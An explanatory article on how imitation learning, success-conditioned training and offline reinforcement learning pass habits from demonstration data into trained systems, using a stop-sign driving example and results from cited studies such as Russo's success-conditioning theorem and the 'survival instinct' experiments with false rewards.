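# How AI systems inherit values from demonstration data that no one chose

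## How recorded behaviour becomes a system's behaviour

In imitation learning, engineers collect records of people or programs doing a task and train a car, robot or chatbot to do the same, instead of writing rules for it. Driving was an early application. Pomerleau's ALVINN steered from camera images, and NVIDIA later trained a network to do the same; *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists both among the most influential examples. The method appeals largely because it can teach skills that are hard to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of current robotics, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

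The same method also picks up behaviour that nobody wanted recorded. California's vehicle code requires drivers to stop at stop signs, and the state's pamphlet for learners specifies a full stop behind the line. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest (1968) observed 391 cars that met no cross traffic at three junctions in Berkeley. Only 14% stopped fully, 62% rolled through very slowly, and the rest slowed a little or not at all. A car trained on those drivers would learn to roll through stop signs, because its training data would include what the drivers did but not the statute.

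### Training on recorded actions

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a driving policy might give a 14% probability to a full stop at an empty junction and 86% to anything else. The demonstrator is the person or program whose actions are recorded. The collector is the organisation that decides whom to record, with what equipment and under what incentives, and what to keep. Demonstration data is recorded behaviour that engineers train a system to reproduce, even if it was recorded for another purpose. Demonstration data that arises as a by-product of some other activity, such as driving to work, is a behaviour log.

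Every such dataset has a behaviour policy, which is the policy that produced the data taken as a whole. Usually no single person follows it. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) point out in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it can come from people, hand-designed controllers or several policies at once. The usual vocabulary somewhat obscures this. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, whom they collectively call "the expert". But a log of ordinary traffic records whoever happened to be driving, whether or not they were proficient.

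In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers cut the recordings into pairs of a situation s and an action a. They then adjust the system until the recorded actions are as probable as possible under its policy π:

maximise (1/N) Σₙ log π(aₙ | sₙ)

For example, suppose the data contain 1,000 approaches to the same sign, 100 of which end in a full stop, and the policy stops with probability q. Apart from the constant factor 1/N, the objective is 100 log q + 900 log(1 − q). This is greatest when 100/q = 900/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.1, the frequency of full stops in the data.

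Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that, with unlimited data, maximising this objective amounts to minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the recorded actions and the policy's actions. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the ideal imitator takes each action as often as it occurs in the data in a given situation. The objective has no term for whether the action was legal, safe or sensible.

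*Physical AI* notes that a system with a low error on the recorded actions may still fail in use, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it meets. Prudencio and colleagues describe how small mistakes lead a policy into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger mistakes. A car that drifts out of its lane for this reason is not copying a driver in the demonstrations.

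The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning alongside behaviour cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, rather than copying the demonstrator's actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a move from how an expert acts to why. The inferred reward still depends on the demonstrations, however. If they come from drivers who roll through empty junctions, the method would naturally infer a reward that ranks saving a few seconds above following the letter of the traffic code.

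### A mixture of demonstrators

When several demonstrators contribute, perfect imitation gives

π(a|s) = Σᵢ P(i|s) πᵢ(a|s)

Here πᵢ is the policy of demonstrator i, and P(i|s) is the share of recordings of situation s that come from that demonstrator. This share is the demonstrator's weight, so a courier who crosses a junction forty times a day counts forty times as much there as a resident who crosses it once a day. The weights also change with the situation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for language models and gives the example of lawyers, who are more likely than other people to comment on questions of law and so carry more weight there.

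In an invented dataset for one stop sign, drivers who never stop fully supply 80% of the recorded approaches, and drivers who stop fully half the time supply the other 20%. The learned probability of a full stop is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The car's behaviour then depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. If it samples from the learned probabilities, it stops fully at one approach in ten. If it always takes the most common action, it never stops fully, although a fifth of the data came from drivers who often did.

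Some systems output a single number, such as a speed, and training pulls that number towards the average of the recordings. If drivers roll across the line at 5 miles per hour in nine of every ten approaches and stop in the rest, the average is 4.5, a speed no recorded driver chose. Datres and colleagues describe the general problem that when demonstrators follow distinct strategies, the mean may match none of them. They found little variety in strategy in the standard simulated robot benchmarks they tested, and plain averaging remained competitive there, so the effect depends on the data.

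A model that favours the most common action in its data can outperform the people who produced that data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model which perfectly imitates an equally weighted pool of demonstrators, all facing the same situations, can never outscore the best of them if it samples from their average behaviour. Concentrating on the most likely action works as a majority vote and can take the model past that limit. The researchers trained chess models on games by human players with ratings capped at 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. When almost all probability was on the most likely moves, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 played at around 1,500, well above anyone in their data. The model capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap, which the researchers attribute to less varied play in its data.

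The majority vote removes mistakes that players make independently. Abreu and colleagues built artificial experts who each knew only a fifth of a set of facts and made unrelated errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. They add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote isn't guaranteed to remove. Rolling through a stop sign is a shared habit, so a system that follows the majority would do it every time.

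The formula also depends on what counts as part of the situation. In a subset of his observations, Feest found that 78% of drivers stopped fully when there was cross traffic and 15% when there was none. A system that can detect the crossing car can learn both rates. Drivers also stopped more often with a passenger (21%) than alone (10%), but this variation would look random in a log that didn't record passengers.

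### Norms, incentives and artefacts

Calling a learned regularity a "value" suggests that somebody considers something good, or at least acceptable, and would still do so in cases the record doesn't cover. How well the word fits depends on where the regularity comes from.

Norms are what demonstrators treat as acceptable. Feest suggests that a "living law" permits the slow roll, since most drivers made one and only 4% went through without slowing. It is partly fair to call this a value, because the drivers distinguish between rolling slowly through an empty junction and speeding across it, and a system trained on them would tend to make the same distinction. But the reasons for behaviour can't be observed from the behaviour alone. Feest distinguishes compliance, which requires knowing a rule and intending to follow it, from outward conformity. He excluded cars that waited for cross traffic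 because their drivers might have stopped for the other car and not for the sign. Demonstration data of this sort contain only the conformity, so talk of values can attribute to both the drivers and the trained system a respect or contempt for the rule that nobody has observed.

Incentives are what demonstrators, or the collector, gained or lost by acting as they did. In Berkeley in 1966, only 617 of 22,158 citations for moving violations concerned stop signs, so a driver who rolled through one risked little. Suppose a delivery firm pays by the parcel and later trains a car on its vans' logs. If the firm wanted its drivers to hurry, the haste in the logs expresses the firm's value, even if they resented it. But if the firm wanted parcels delivered and never thought about junctions, "value" is too strong a word, because the rolling stops are a side effect of the pay scheme.

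Artefacts are traces that equipment and recording leave in the data, and "value" is the wrong word for nearly all of them. They can be large in robotics, because a person who demonstrates a task with a robot arm has to work through some device. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, model the recorded action as the person's own policy passed through a device-specific modifier. A joystick-style controller, for example, makes straight lines easy, so a robot trained on its recordings may move in straight lines even though it has no preference for them and the operator perhaps had none either.

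The three can overlap. Most of the 12 students in the same study preferred guiding the robot arm by hand for completing a particular task, but most said they would use teleoperation (steering the robot through a controller) to collect data in bulk. Hand-guiding was the most physically demanding method, and each demonstration had to be replayed afterwards. An incentive to save effort can therefore affect which device's traces end up in large datasets.

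### Where traits enter

Four things affect which traits get into demonstration data: who acts, what incentives they have, what the equipment records, and what the collector keeps. All four shaped the driving logs that Basulto-Elias, Hallmark and colleagues (2023) collected for *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults*, using sensors and cameras in the personal cars of drivers in Omaha, Nebraska. They were studying ageing, but a collector of training data faces the same choices.

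The final sample was 68 people aged 65 to 90, all from the area around one medical centre. The researchers excluded anyone who had dementia or a sleep disorder or took certain medications. They told participants to drive as they normally would, but there was a camera in the cabin. Feest's figures for accompanied drivers give some reason to think that having company affects how people drive, and a camera may have a similar but weaker effect. The sensors took readings every second. A coder watching the video could see head turns but not eye movements, so a system trained on those labels could learn to associate stopping with head turns but would have no data on where the driver was looking.

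The team then dropped junctions in commercial areas and approaches in snow, and kept two approaches per recording period where someone passed the same sign repeatedly. Out of 4,226 videos, 2,596 approaches remained, and 960 of those approaches (37%) were full stops.

Selecting which observations to include can change a base rate substantially, even when the recorded behaviour stays the same. In the set of observations that Feest used to compare traffic conditions, 34% of 241 cars stopped fully. Excluding the 72 that met cross traffic lowers the figure to 15%. If a system can see cross traffic, dropping those 72 cars removes its examples of that situation but doesn't change its behaviour at empty junctions. The learned probability of stopping falls by more than half if the system can't see cross traffic.

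### When to call a trait inherited

An inherited trait is a regularity in a trained system's behaviour that comes from how its data arose and that no one specified. Three pieces of evidence are needed to establish one:

- the trait is in the data;
- the trait is in the trained system;
- changing the data changes the trait.

The first two pieces of evidence together are only suggestive. A car may roll through stop signs because its training data are full of rolling stops, or because an engineer decided that it should. The second explanation is plausible. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 study that measured "California Rolls" in Los Angeles, suggests using such data to make autonomous cars behave more like human drivers, partly to avoid rear-end collisions. If a manufacturer knowingly adopted that proposal, the roll would be a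 design decision, and could be criticised as one, rather than an inherited trait. The third piece of evidence separates the two explanations.

Li and colleagues came close to a full test. One demonstrator, equally practised on every device, recorded 100 demonstrations per task by hand-guiding, with a virtual-reality controller and with a spacemouse (a small joystick-like device). The learning method stayed the same throughout. Hand-guided data produced the most successful robots at opening a drawer and turning over a glass. Those robots did worse at pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle, because hand-guiding recorded positions without forces and the correction for this left jerky actions in the data. Changing the device therefore changed what the trained robots could do. However, the researchers measured jerkiness only in the recordings, and judged the robots by success rates, so it is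 unclear how jerky the robots' own movements were.

The mixture formula makes the third step more exact by predicting how large the change should be. In the invented stop-sign data, suppose the collector deletes half of the approaches by drivers who never stop. The drivers who sometimes stop now supply a third of the data, and the probability of a full stop should rise from 10% to about 17%. A car that samples its actions from these probabilities would stop more often. A car that always takes the most common action would still roll through every time, and somebody watching only its behaviour would wrongly conclude that the data had no influence on it. Testing such a system therefore requires examining the probabilities behind its chosen action. The same caution applies to conditioning, in which a system receives a quality label with each training example and a request for good behaviour when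 it is used, because the request itself can shift the probabilities.

Changing one thing in a dataset without changing others is also hard. In the Omaha log, drivers whose sight had declined more were more likely to stop fully. If a collector kept only the full stops, the data would include a larger share of drivers with poorer vision, and so more of anything else they do differently when driving. It would be cleaner to keep the same drivers on the same roads and ask them to stop fully at the line.

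## What asking for successful behaviour changes, and what it leaves alone

Asking drivers to stop fully at the line would require new recordings. Conditioning takes less work because it uses a log the collector already has. The collector labels each trajectory (the record of one whole attempt, such as a trip) with its outcome, and engineers train a policy to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label together. To request driving like that in the successful trips, they give the policy a label such as "arrived safely" while the car is on the road, before anyone knows how the trip will end.

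The approach is appealing partly because it can use poor recordings. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) pointed out that actions with mediocre results are correct examples for a policy that aims at a mediocre result. They trained on all their data and then asked for a higher reward. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) did much the same with the type of neural network that underlies chatbots. Their label is the return, the total reward still to come in a trajectory. They wrote in their abstract that the system "simply outputs the optimal actions".

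Developers of language models often filter instead of labelling. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the demonstrator is itself a model. As *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the method, developers sample several of the model's solutions to a problem, keep those with the correct final answer and train on them.

If the outcome is either success or failure, labelling and filtering aim at the same policy. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two on simulated tasks with a reward only at the end. Filtering, which copies only the best trajectories, beat Decision Transformer, which uses labels, on seven of nine locomotion datasets, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4. It also did slightly better on two robot-arm tasks. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, so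 calling the methods equivalent on these tasks is safer than calling filtering superior. Omori and colleagues suggest that in such tasks the label only indicates which trajectories are good.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

In the earlier log of 1,000 approaches to a stop sign, full stops had a base rate (how often an action occurs in the data in a given situation) of 10%. Suppose a grader labels each approach lawful or unlawful. It labels 90% of the full stops lawful, but also mislabels 10% of the other approaches as lawful. That leaves 90 full stops and 90 other approaches labelled lawful, so a policy that imitates the approaches labelled lawful makes a full stop half the time.

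The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of action a among successful recordings of situation s is the probability of a and success together, divided by the probability of success. The first of these is the base rate of a times the chance of success after a. If π₀ is the behaviour policy and π₊ is the conditioned policy, then

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × P(success|s,a) / P(success|s)

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same expression with a requested return in place of success. If an action succeeds exactly as often as the average action, its fraction is 1, so it keeps its base rate however good the requested outcome is.

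With invented success rates, the stop-sign log gives these results:

| Label requested | Chance of label after a full stop | Chance of label otherwise | Full stops after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 0.999 | 0.998 | 10.01% |
| Punctual arrival | 0.80 | 0.90 | 9.0% |
| Judged lawful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |

Nearly every trip ends safely, so a safe arrival is almost no evidence of how the driver approached the sign, even though a full stop halves the risk of an accident in this example. Accidents are more informative. A policy conditioned on an unsafe arrival would stop fully only 5.3% of the time, about half the base rate.

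Conditioning on success can multiply an action's base rate by at most 1/P(success|s), because no action can succeed more than 100% of the time. Here 99.81% of trips are safe, so even if an action guaranteed safety, its probability could rise only from 10% to 10.02%. If no driver in the log ever stopped, the base rate of stopping would be zero and no label could raise it.

Engineers can exaggerate the label when the system is in use. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, sample actions in proportion to

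π₀(a|s) × P(label|s,a)ʷ

where w is a weight they can change without retraining. Setting w to 2 would raise full stops under the "lawful" label from 50% to 90%. Under "safe arrival", even a weight of 100 would bring them only to 10.9%. In their experiments, larger weights produced better policies up to a point where the policies diverged, and the cost along the way was that behaviour moved further from the data.

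### The problem that conditioning solves

Conditioning doesn't output the optimal actions in the stop-sign example, but *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows exactly what it does optimise. Let Q(s,a) be the chance of success if the demonstrators take action a in situation s and then carry on as usual, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions they take in s. The advantage of an action is Q − V, or how much better it is than their average choice.

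A trust-region method looks for the policy with the greatest estimated gain within a limited distance of the old policy. The limit matters because the estimate relies on data from the old policy and becomes unreliable far away from it. Russo proves that conditioning on success solves a problem of this kind. It maximises the total advantage over the situations that the demonstrators visited, subject to a limit on the chi-squared divergence from their behaviour:

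χ²(π‖π₀) = Σₐ (π(a|s) − π₀(a|s))² / π₀(a|s)

The base rate in the denominator makes it expensive to raise the probability of a rare action and fairly cheap to drop an action altogether. In most trust-region methods an engineer picks the size of the limit. In conditioning, the data fix it through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s,a) / mean of Q(s,a))²

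The standard deviation and the mean both weight each action by how often the demonstrators chose it. Action-influence measures how much the choice of action changes the chance of success, relative to the average chance of success. It is zero if the demonstrators always did the same thing, or if everything they did worked equally well.

Russo then shows that three quantities are equal at every state (his term for a situation): the relative improvement, the chi-squared distance the policy moves, and the action-influence. Relative improvement is the expected gain from choosing one action in the new way and then continuing as the demonstrators would, divided by V(s).

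The "lawful" label illustrates the identity. Before conditioning, 18% of approaches have the label, and afterwards 50% do, a relative improvement of 1.78. The policy moves by 0.4²/0.1 + 0.4²/0.9, which is also 1.78. Q has a standard deviation of 0.24 and a mean of 0.18, and the square of their ratio is 1.78 too. All three quantities are about 0.001 for punctual arrival and about 0.00000009 for safe arrival.

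Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which the only decision is which of two arms to pull. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of pulling them to 0.495 and 0.505, respectively. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gain available from always pulling the better arm. The action-influence is 0.0001.

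Conditioning on success copies the mix of arms among the successful pulls. Since both arms succeed at almost the same rate, this mix is almost the same as before, even when there is enough data to see which arm is better and pull only that one. Each round of conditioning multiplies the odds in favour of the better arm by about 1.02, so it would take 230 rounds, each with fresh data from the latest policy, to reach 99%. A developer can run more rounds by sampling new answers from a language model, but a fixed log of human driving allows only one.

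Russo considers this failure fairly benign because engineers can detect it without new trials. They can compare the conditioned policy with the behaviour policy on successful trajectories they already have, and if the two are nearly identical, conditioning has achieved little. He also proves that exact conditioning never lowers the chance of success, but the proof concerns the ideal policy and mostly leaves aside the errors of networks trained on limited data.

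### Thresholds and luck

Russo's theorem applies only when success is a yes-or-no event, but many tasks have scores. To convert them, Russo scales the return to between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. A trajectory with a scaled return of 0.7 then has a 70% chance of counting as a success, so raising the success rate is the same as raising the average return.

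The common practice is to set a threshold instead and count everything above it as a success. Russo treats the threshold as a proxy for the real objective and works out what it costs. Compared with faithful labels, a proxy multiplies the one-step gain on the real objective by

√(action-influence under the proxy / action-influence under the faithful label) × correlation

where the correlation is between the advantages of the actions under the two criteria. A demanding threshold can separate good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, which raises the first factor. It can also favour actions that are merely erratic, which lowers the second.

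He illustrates both effects with 100 arms. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, but their rewards are often near 0 or 1, and one reliably gives around 0.9. Moderately high thresholds select the reliable arm and do much better than faithful labels. At even higher thresholds, the erratic arms exceed the threshold more often than the reliable one does, and performance falls below that of the original data.

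A two-action example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how asking for a high return can lower the average return. With one choice of numbers, the first action always returns 0.9, the second returns 1 with 10% probability and otherwise 0, and the demonstrators choose each equally often. A policy asked for a return of 1 always takes the second action, because the first never gives exactly 1. The average return drops from 0.5 to 0.1. This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem, since the chance of getting exactly 1 doubles from 5% to 10%. With Russo's faithful labels, the policy would take the first action 90% of the time and average 0.82.

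Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) make the same objection in *You Can't Count on Luck*, using a gambling example. A policy asked for a reward of 1 still gambles a third of the time, because some of the recordings that earned 1 were winning gambles, and its reward averages −0.17. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues likewise warn in *Dichotomy of Control* that an occasional high return may owe more to randomness than to the actions taken. Imitating those actions would not reproduce a return that came from luck.

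### Better than the data, short of the best

Some of the disagreement about conditioning comes from different standards of comparison. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ask when conditioning finds the best possible policy. They show that it comes close if the environment is nearly deterministic, the requested return occurs often enough in the data, and the engineers know which return to request. They also give a counterexample in which the better action is rare. With its free parameter set to 0.1, the counterexample has the same numbers as the "lawful" label above, with a base rate of 10% and success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. They count the result as a failure because the policy succeeds 50% of the time when 90% was possible. By the standard of Russo's theorem, it is an improvement because the demonstrators succeeded 18% of the time. Both are correct, but someone who wants the car to obey the law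 will care more about the shortfall from 90%.

Longer tasks add another obstacle, known as stitching. Suppose one driver takes a fast road to a bridge and a slow road after it, and another does the reverse. A planner could combine the two fast halves. Conditioning on total travel time can't do this in general, because no recorded trip has the total the combination would have. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) proposes asking at each step for the best outcome the data contain from that point onwards, instead of a total for the whole trip.

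*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves that retraining a policy by conditioning on outcomes can make it worse, which appears to contradict Russo directly. The system it studies has several goals and already has a separate policy for each. The engineers pool recordings of everything the system did, label them with the outcomes reached, and train it again. The paper splits this process into two steps. Pooling averages the policies for all the goals, and conditioning then reweights the average towards the requested goal. The second step always helps, but the first can do more harm than the second repairs. In one of the paper's examples, the net loss is about 13%.

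The two results are consistent because they compare the conditioned policy with different baselines. Russo compares it with the pooled behaviour that produced the data, and Eysenbach and colleagues agree that it beats that baseline. For their negative result, they compare it with the policy the system already had for the particular goal. They also show that the problem goes away if there is only one desired outcome and the system pursues only that one while collecting data.

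In one of their experiments, a simple navigation task, the system received one goal nine times as often as the other. Ordinary conditioning learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because the pooled actions leaned towards the common goal. Their correction, which divides out the pooled behaviour, improved results by a median of 3% on standard benchmark tasks, but by 149% when they deliberately skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. Behaviour logs are probably closer to the skewed data, because the people in them pursued their own purposes in whatever proportions happened to arise.

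Trained systems can also miss the outcome that engineers request. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Decision Transformer that takes targets for both reward and total safety cost. Depending on the task, the trained policies exceeded the requested cost, were far more cautious than requested, or did one at some targets and the other at others. Their remedy is to adjust the targets through careful trials in the real environment, which requires more than logged data.

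### Habits outside the label

Russo's guarantee concerns the probability of success under whichever label the collector chose. He doesn't discuss other traits of the behaviour, but his formula implies that they have no such guarantee. The theorem holds exactly in the car example, where asking for punctual arrivals raises punctuality from 89.0% to 89.1% but also makes the car break the law more often, by lowering the rate of full stops from 10% to 9%.

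The same algebra gives the size of the change. If a fraction p of the recorded actions in situation s show some trait, conditioning changes that fraction by

r × √(p(1 − p)) × √I(s)

where r is the correlation, across the recorded actions, between showing the trait and the chance of success. Action-influence therefore limits how far any habit can move in a given situation, and the correlation determines the direction. For full stops and punctuality, r is −1 and the change is −1 percentage point. If r is zero, the habit stays at its base rate even when conditioning changes a great deal else. Using a turn signal at an empty junction probably has almost no effect on whether the car arrives on time, so a car asked for punctual driving would signal there about as often as the recorded drivers did.

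An action can be correlated with success or failure without causing either. In the invented log of the previous section, drivers who never stop fully made 80% of the approaches, and drivers who stop fully half the time made the rest. Suppose the first group arrives on time on 91.25% of trips, and the second on 80% of trips whether or not they stop at the sign, so stopping makes nobody late. The combined log still shows punctuality of 0.80 after a full stop and 0.90 otherwise, the same figures as in the table. A car that can't tell the two groups apart would again stop fully 9.0% of the time, because asking for punctuality gives more weight to the faster drivers, including everything else they do differently.

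## Offline benchmarks where the wrong reward still produces good behaviour

Conditioning ties a policy to how often people took each action. Offline reinforcement learning seems to give engineers more control. They attach a numerical reward to every recorded step, and an algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward, using only the fixed dataset rather than trying out new actions. An action that is rare in the data can become the usual one if it leads to more reward, so one would expect the choice of reward to matter a great deal.

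Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on standard datasets after setting the rewards to zero, randomising them or reversing their sign, and found that many of the agents still behaved well. In one case a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, learned to travel forwards without falling, even though the rewards in its data favoured going backwards and penalised staying upright.

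### Pessimism

Most of these algorithms estimate how much total reward will follow each action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action tries it, gets less reward than expected and corrects the estimate. Prudencio and colleagues note that methods that rely on these corrections often fail on fixed data. If a driving log contains no examples of overtaking on the hard shoulder, an algorithm may wrongly rate it as an excellent way to save time, and nothing in the log will correct the error.

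The usual remedy is pessimism, which means avoiding or undervaluing actions that the data don't cover. Some methods keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. Others subtract a penalty from the estimated value of rarely recorded actions, or deliberately learn estimates that are too low. Pessimism also affects well-covered actions that lead to situations where the recordings stop, because the algorithm assigns low values to what comes next and this lowers the value of everything that leads there.

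A pessimistic agent tends to stay, over the long term, in situations that the data cover, which Li and colleagues call a "survival instinct". Behaviour cloning lacks this tendency because it picks recorded actions one step at a time, and it can follow them into a dead end.

### A grid with lava and a key

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a five-by-five grid. An agent has 20 steps to turn or move forward. The reward is +1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100 identical episodes the agent takes the best route to the key, and in 400 identical episodes it runs into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps are over. The successful episodes are therefore longer, which Li and colleagues call length bias.

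Behaviour cloning copies the majority behaviour in the data, which leads into the lava, and scores −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI reaches the key and scores 0.92, the highest possible score, with the true rewards and with each of the three false ones.

PEVI works backwards from the last step and gives a very low value to any situation from which no recording continues. Suppose this value is −10, a number chosen here for illustration. The lava route ends in such a situation, so its total includes the −10. The key route lasts the full 20 steps, so its total doesn't. (This leaves out a further penalty for rarely recorded actions, which PEVI doesn't need in such a predictable grid.)

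| Rewards in the data | Total for the lava route | Total for the key route |
|---|---|---|
| True | about −11 | 0.92 |
| Zero | −10 | 0 |
| Negated | about −9 | −0.92 |

Random rewards between 0 and 1 also favour the key route, because it is longer and collects more of them. But the pessimism has to be strong enough. With −1 in place of −10, the lava route would total about 0 under negated rewards and beat the key route.

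The result also depends on when the researchers stopped recording each episode. If every episode had lasted 20 steps, including those where the agent hit the lava, a zero reward would have given the agent no reason to prefer the key.

### The formal conditions

Let μ be the distribution of recorded situations and actions. Let J(π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less, and let J̃(π) be the same total using the rewards in the data. Let C(π) be the expected number of steps, discounted in the same way, on which π does something with μ(s,a) = 0, meaning something the data don't contain. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

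maximise J̃(π) subject to C(π) ≤ 0

C can't be negative, so a policy satisfies the constraint only if it never leaves the data. The reward, correct or not, only determines which of these policies is chosen.

A false reward is harmless if every policy it might select is good by the true reward. Li and colleagues call this positive data bias. Formally, μ is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of possible rewards if

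J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

for every reward in the set, every δ ≥ 0 and every policy π that solves the constrained problem to within δ. Here π* is the best policy under the true reward, and O(δ) is an error that shrinks in proportion to δ. In the grid, only the key route stays inside the data for all 20 steps, so ε is zero.

Their main theorem combines the two parts. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of π* by at most ε + O(η), and its discounted chance of leaving the data is at most η, which shrinks with more pessimism and more data. The theorem requires that rewards are bounded, that the data cover what the best policy would do, and that small departures from the data can't bring large gains in J̃.

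Recordings of an optimal policy have positive bias, since an agent can stay within them only by doing what that policy did. Length bias can have the same effect even if the demonstrators were poor. In that case, the information comes from the collector's decision about when to stop recording.

### Results with false rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; IQL and CQL, which are popular with practitioners; and Decision Transformer, the return-conditioned method from the previous section. They used 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection, which covered the hopper along with a two-legged walker and a running robot called the half-cheetah. Another 15 came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

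D4RL scores put a random policy near 0 and an expert near 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from many policies, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert policies. ATAC's average scores over ten runs included these:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
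| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, agents trained on false rewards beat cloning by about 40 points, so they did more than imitate the recordings. Episodes in this task end when the robot falls, and a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. The recorded policy lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, while the agents trained on zero rewards lasted nearly all 1,000.

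The effect is weaker on medium-replay data, which contain many ways of staying upright, some much better than others. It largely disappears for the half-cheetah, whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. False rewards mostly did no better than cloning there, and they did considerably worse on the medium-expert data. The expert data are an exception because nearly everything in them is worth copying.

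The rewards hardly affected Decision Transformer's scores. On the medium hopper data it scored 62.4 with true rewards and 62.6 with negated ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because it doesn't explicitly maximise the return. Its robust scores are therefore poor evidence for the pessimism explanation.

Results on the robot-arm tasks were mixed. ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with true rewards and 92% with negated ones, compared with 58% for cloning. But its success at opening a drawer fell from 72% with true rewards to 35% with zero rewards, while cloning reached 88%. CQL opened a door in 82% of trials with true rewards and 7% with zero rewards.

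### How firmly the experiments support the explanation

When Li and colleagues trained on false rewards in the hopper and walker experiments, they also deleted the steps on which the robot fell, because otherwise falling could count as a way of staying inside the data. They repeated the true-reward runs with the same deletion. ATAC then scored 88.1 on the medium hopper data, still slightly below its scores with false rewards. On data from a random hopper policy, however, the deletion raised its true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8. Its score with zero rewards was 22.6, so the deletion accounts for most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards.

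CQL's score on the medium walker data fell from 81.4 with true rewards to 2.0 with zero rewards. The deletion explains this drop, because CQL scored only 2.1 with true rewards when the deletion was applied. The drop is therefore not evidence that CQL needs correct rewards.

A second complication is that the researchers used the real task to tune every algorithm except Decision Transformer. For each dataset and false reward, they tried up to four settings that affect pessimism and kept the one that performed best on the real task. The true objective therefore influenced the results even when it was absent from the training data. An engineer without a correct reward would have to choose the setting some other way, and might do worse.

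Li and colleagues introduced the bias in Meta-World themselves. Its episodes normally all last 500 steps, but the researchers ended them at success and marked the final state as one where the agent could remain forever. They acknowledge that data from the unmodified version generally lack positive bias. The results show what a collector's stopping rule can do, but not how common such rules are. Training on the same recordings without the success markers would be a good test of the explanation, because it would change little besides the suspected cause. The D4RL comparisons isolate that cause less well, since those datasets differ in their robots and demonstrators as well as in episode length.

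### Safer than the reward, or harder to redirect

On an optimistic reading, careful data collection can protect against a badly designed reward. If the data contain only safe situations, and some policy can stay within them, the theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely leave them. Li and colleagues point out that developers might therefore avoid collecting harmful examples, such as records of injured patients, just to teach a system what not to do.

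They tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which unsafe steps carry a cost. They deleted those steps and trained ATAC on the rest without giving it the costs. It stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety algorithm on each task. On the four circling tasks, though, its costs were roughly three to six times the limit, and the specialised algorithms did much better. The agents had the correct task rewards, so this experiment tests filtering, not robustness to false rewards. The evidence that agents stay safe with false rewards comes mainly from how long the hopper and walker stayed upright.

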